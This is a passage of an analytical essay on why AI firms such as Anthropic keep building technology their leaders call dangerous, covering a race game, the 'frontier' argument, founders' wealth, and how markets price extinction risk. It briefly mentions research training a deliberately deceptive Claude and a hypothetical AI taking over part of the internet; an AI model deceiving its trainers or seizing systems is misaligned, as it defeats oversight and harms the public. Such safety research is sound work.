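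| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs if catastrophe costs each firm 100 | Payoffs if it costs each firm 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 20 each | −40 each |
| One races | 15% | 61.5 for the racer, −6.5 for the other | 16.5 for the racer, −51.5 for the other |
| Neither races | 5% | 42.5 each | 27.5 each |

For example, if both firms race, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning 100. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore 40 − 20 = 20.

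If each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A firm that races gets 61.5 instead of 42.5 if the other holds back, and 20 instead of −6.5 if the other races. Both firms therefore race and get 20 each, although they would get 42.5 each if both held back.

A law could get both firms to hold back. If a government fined any firm 27 for racing, holding back would become the better choice whatever the other firm did. Neither would race, so neither would pay the fine, and each would be 22.5 better off than if both had raced. Both firms should therefore want such a law. A firm that thought AI was harmless would gain nothing from it, because in this game its payoff would be 50 whether both firms raced or both held back.

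Greater fear of catastrophe can lead firms to hold back, but not reliably, because two firms that are both terrified of what they are building can still race if neither trusts the other. When a catastrophe loses each firm 400, a firm does better to hold back if the other does too (a payoff of 27.5 instead of 16.5), but better to race if the other races (−40 instead of −51.5). It should hold back only if it is at least 51% sure that the other firm will. Only when the loss exceeds 630 should a firm hold back whatever its rival does.

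This fits much of what Amodei has said. Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* reports that in December 2025 he argued companies had to take investment risks to stay competitive and to counter authoritarian rivals. He also accused some unnamed competitors of taking foolish risks. A year later he wrote that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

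However, unlike the firms in the game, real developers help create the race they are in. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to have AI help build its successors, and it tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Amodei gave this use of AI to build AI as a reason for slowing down.

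The race explanation also implies that a firm racing only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds them all. OpenAI's lobbying has not always fit this. The company objected that SB 1047 would slow innovation, even though the bill would have bound its main American rivals too. That objection is odd if OpenAI wants everyone to slow down, though the company could reply that a state law would not restrain Chinese developers.

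### The argument for being at the frontier

Anthropic's founders have always had another reason for building the technology they fear. They believed that if someone was going to build powerful AI, it should be people who took the danger seriously, and they left OpenAI because they thought it was not developing AI safely enough. Amodei calls this a "middle way". He argues that if careful people refuse to build AI, they deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is reckless.

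A careful developer might help by building powerful AI first and making fewer mistakes. It might also show competitors that safety is good for business, and so start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. In a 2025 interview with Big Technology, he hoped that Anthropic's size would give it influence over the rest of the industry. By this reasoning, a developer worried about catastrophe has a duty to invest more, because if it fell far behind it would lose both its influence and its chance of finishing first.

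Anthropic also argues that safety research needs advanced models. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Evan Hubinger's plan to train a deceptive version of Claude and see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. A weak model might deceive so clumsily that researchers would learn little. In its 2026 draft prospectus, Anthropic still maintained that AI would have to become more powerful to become safer, although The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that greater power also makes dangerous behaviour more likely. Anthropic's argument is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but a weaker reason to start another company to build them, since outside evaluators can study a model that someone else has trained.

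Whether a careful developer makes the world safer depends mostly on how its rivals respond. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the careful firm. If it competes, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and its AI would carry a 10% risk. If its rivals behave as before, the overall risk falls to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and the risk from their AI rises to 25%, the overall risk returns to 20%. If the risk from their AI rises any further, the careful firm's presence has made catastrophe more likely.

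There is evidence that Anthropic has both encouraged rivals to adopt safety policies and put more commercial pressure on them. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks of their own. But Anthropic also sells coding tools that helped it overtake OpenAI in revenue, and rivals have had to respond to those too. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

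The industry's history is a reason for doubt. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if nobody could stop the development of AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safer company, and Musk started xAI in 2023 because he thought he could trust neither OpenAI nor Google. Each founder could sincerely believe that he was the careful one, but together they increased the number of leading developers from one to four. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, additional teams usually increase the risk of disaster.

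The argument also justifies carrying on and raising more money for as long as some competitor seems less careful. It would be more persuasive if the people who make it said what would convince them that their company was doing more harm than good.

### Private gains and shared losses

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns a stake worth about $20 billion, according to Reuters estimates cited in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. Together they sold almost $2 billion of shares in November. NPR puts the combined equity of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though some certainly own far more than others.

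People who believe AI could cause extinction may still choose to get rich by building it, because one person's decision changes the overall risk very little. Suppose a founder believes that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that his own company adds half a percentage point to this because others would build it anyway. By carrying on, he accepts an extra 1-in-200 chance of dying and keeps $20 billion. People who climb Everest accept a risk of about 1 in 100 with no financial reward. But across eight billion people, the founder's half a percentage point amounts to 40 million expected deaths, and almost all of that risk falls on others.

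Limited liability protects companies in much the same way. Anthropic, for example, told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI accident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Greed doesn't fully explain the behaviour of Anthropic's founders. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Mowshowitz, the founders also collectively control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to race, and if Anthropic does so, it is by the founders' choice.

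Money could still influence that choice. A trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission appoints four of the company's seven directors, but the founders can dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. He also expects investors to press the company when a safety decision hurts the share price. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure.

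People with billions of dollars at stake can be honest and still find the arguments for continuing development slightly more convincing than they otherwise would. The argument for being at the frontier leaves a lot of room for this bias because it depends on guesses about how competitors will behave.

### Why share prices barely react to extinction

Investors normally pay less for a company they expect to run into trouble. If a drug company's main product has a 10% chance of failing, for example, its shares lose value compared with those of other companies. But a 10% chance of human extinction lowers the value of all shares, because a share in Anthropic and a share in a supermarket would both pay nothing afterwards. An investor who fears extinction therefore has very little reason to sell Anthropic shares and buy supermarket shares.

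Bonds are usually safer than shares because a company in financial difficulty pays its lenders before its shareholders. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's bonds would be no safer than its shares if its AI killed everyone.

Professional investors have even less reason to act on such a fear. A fund manager who sells her AI shares because she fears extinction gains nothing if she is right, and if she is wrong and the shares double, her clients will move their money to someone else.

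The risk of extinction should lower the price of AI shares slightly more than that of other shares, because investors expect most of the profits many years from now, when an extinction is more likely to have happened. Share prices should also respond to smaller disasters that people survive. If an AI system took over part of the internet, for example, people could sue its developer, and governments could restrict the whole industry. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise the question of whether developers will be able to keep growing, which is more immediate than the threat to humanity. Investors therefore give companies a reason to prevent embarrassing, recoverable accidents, but hardly any reason to prevent extinction.

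Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that extinction risk should have a more visible effect on interest rates. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People save because they expect to want the money later. If they thought humanity would soon be gone, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. If they expected AI to make everyone enormously rich, they would also have less need to save. Either belief should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

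In a standard formula, the real interest rate is roughly:

real rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven spending × growth) + yearly chance of extinction

If impatience is 1%, aversion to uneven spending is 1 and the economy is growing by 1.5% a year, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If growth rose to 10%, the rate would be 11%. If growth stayed at 1.5%, a 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate from 2.5% to 4.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found in data from several countries that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets expected neither outcome in the next 30 years.

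Their argument is about what investors believe, and investors may be wrong. It also rules out extreme beliefs better than moderate ones. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, so even if every investor accepted it, real rates would rise by about one percentage point. Wars, government debt and inflation can easily move rates that much. Borrowing costs were rising by November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*, but developers' demand for money to build data centres and the war with Iran could both have contributed.

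### Investors who doubt the danger or like the sound of it

Many investors probably don't believe that AI will kill everyone. The median superforecaster in 2022 put the chance of this happening by 2100 at well under 1%, and an investor who agrees would pay more attention to revenue growth. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang has said the warnings do damage, bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares.

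Some buyers didn't need an opinion on the risk of extinction. Funds that track share indexes had to buy, and the analytics firm Intropic estimated that they would take about 28% of the shares on offer, according to Head Topics. The companies that bought shares privately included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and several chipmakers. These are mostly suppliers that profit when Anthropic has more money to spend on computing, so investing would make sense for them even if they thought its shares were slightly overpriced.

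Other investors may believe the warning and become keener to buy. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if AI becomes extremely powerful and everyone survives, $50 if AI disappoints, and nothing if AI kills everyone. An investor thinks there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and a one-in-five chance that such AI would be fatal. The share is worth $88 to him. Then an executive's warning convinces him that the chance of extremely powerful AI is 50%. His estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 4% to 10%, but the share is now worth $145 to him because the good outcome has also become more likely. People who call such warnings hype are usually accusing the speaker of insincerity, but a completely sincere warning could have this effect.

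Commentators looked for this effect on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares jumped on the day of Amodei's second essay. A single day is only anecdotal evidence, and Anthropic had also published research on weaknesses in new encryption standards. World Journal's *Anthropic股價狂飆16% 密碼學有重大突破、與OpenAI齊呼控管AI發展* credits both the research and the company's stance on safety. The German stock market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) records that shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare rose by more than 10%, which the encryption news explains better than a six-week delay at Anthropic does. Large movements were also normal for Anthropic's shares, which had been as low as $73.85 the week before and as high as $115.10 since the listing.

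A real test would need many warnings made on days with little other news. Researchers could compare a developer's share price in the hours after each warning with the prices of similar technology companies. They would have to wait, because OpenAI has postponed its listing and Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks as of 30 November.

Some investors take the warnings seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Two years later he signed the extinction statement and the letter calling for a six-month pause. An investor can be as worried as the executives and still accept one of their reasons for continuing.

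### Which explanations need insincere executives

Only the idea that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors requires them to be insincere. The argument for being at the frontier requires sincerity, because anyone who thought AI was harmless would see no need for a careful company to build it. The race explanation fits sincere executives best, since a firm that sees no danger in going fast has much less reason to ask for limits on everyone. Private gain can influence honest and dishonest people alike. The explanations based on share prices and investors' doubts are about investors, so they don't depend on what executives believe.

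Investment would therefore probably have grown whether or not the warnings were sincere, so its growth is weak evidence either way. Critics are wrong to treat Anthropic's trillion-dollar value as proof that Amodei doesn't mean what he says. But sincerity isn't very reassuring. A dishonest executive who secretly thought AI was safe might be right that it is, whereas two honest firms in the worked game can both fear a catastrophe and still raise its probability from 5% to 20%.

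Executives' motives will matter more if Congress proposes a law that would slow every American developer equally. A developer that has been racing only because of its American rivals should support such a law, even if it is expensive, while one that mainly wants the rewards of winning will look for reasons to oppose it.
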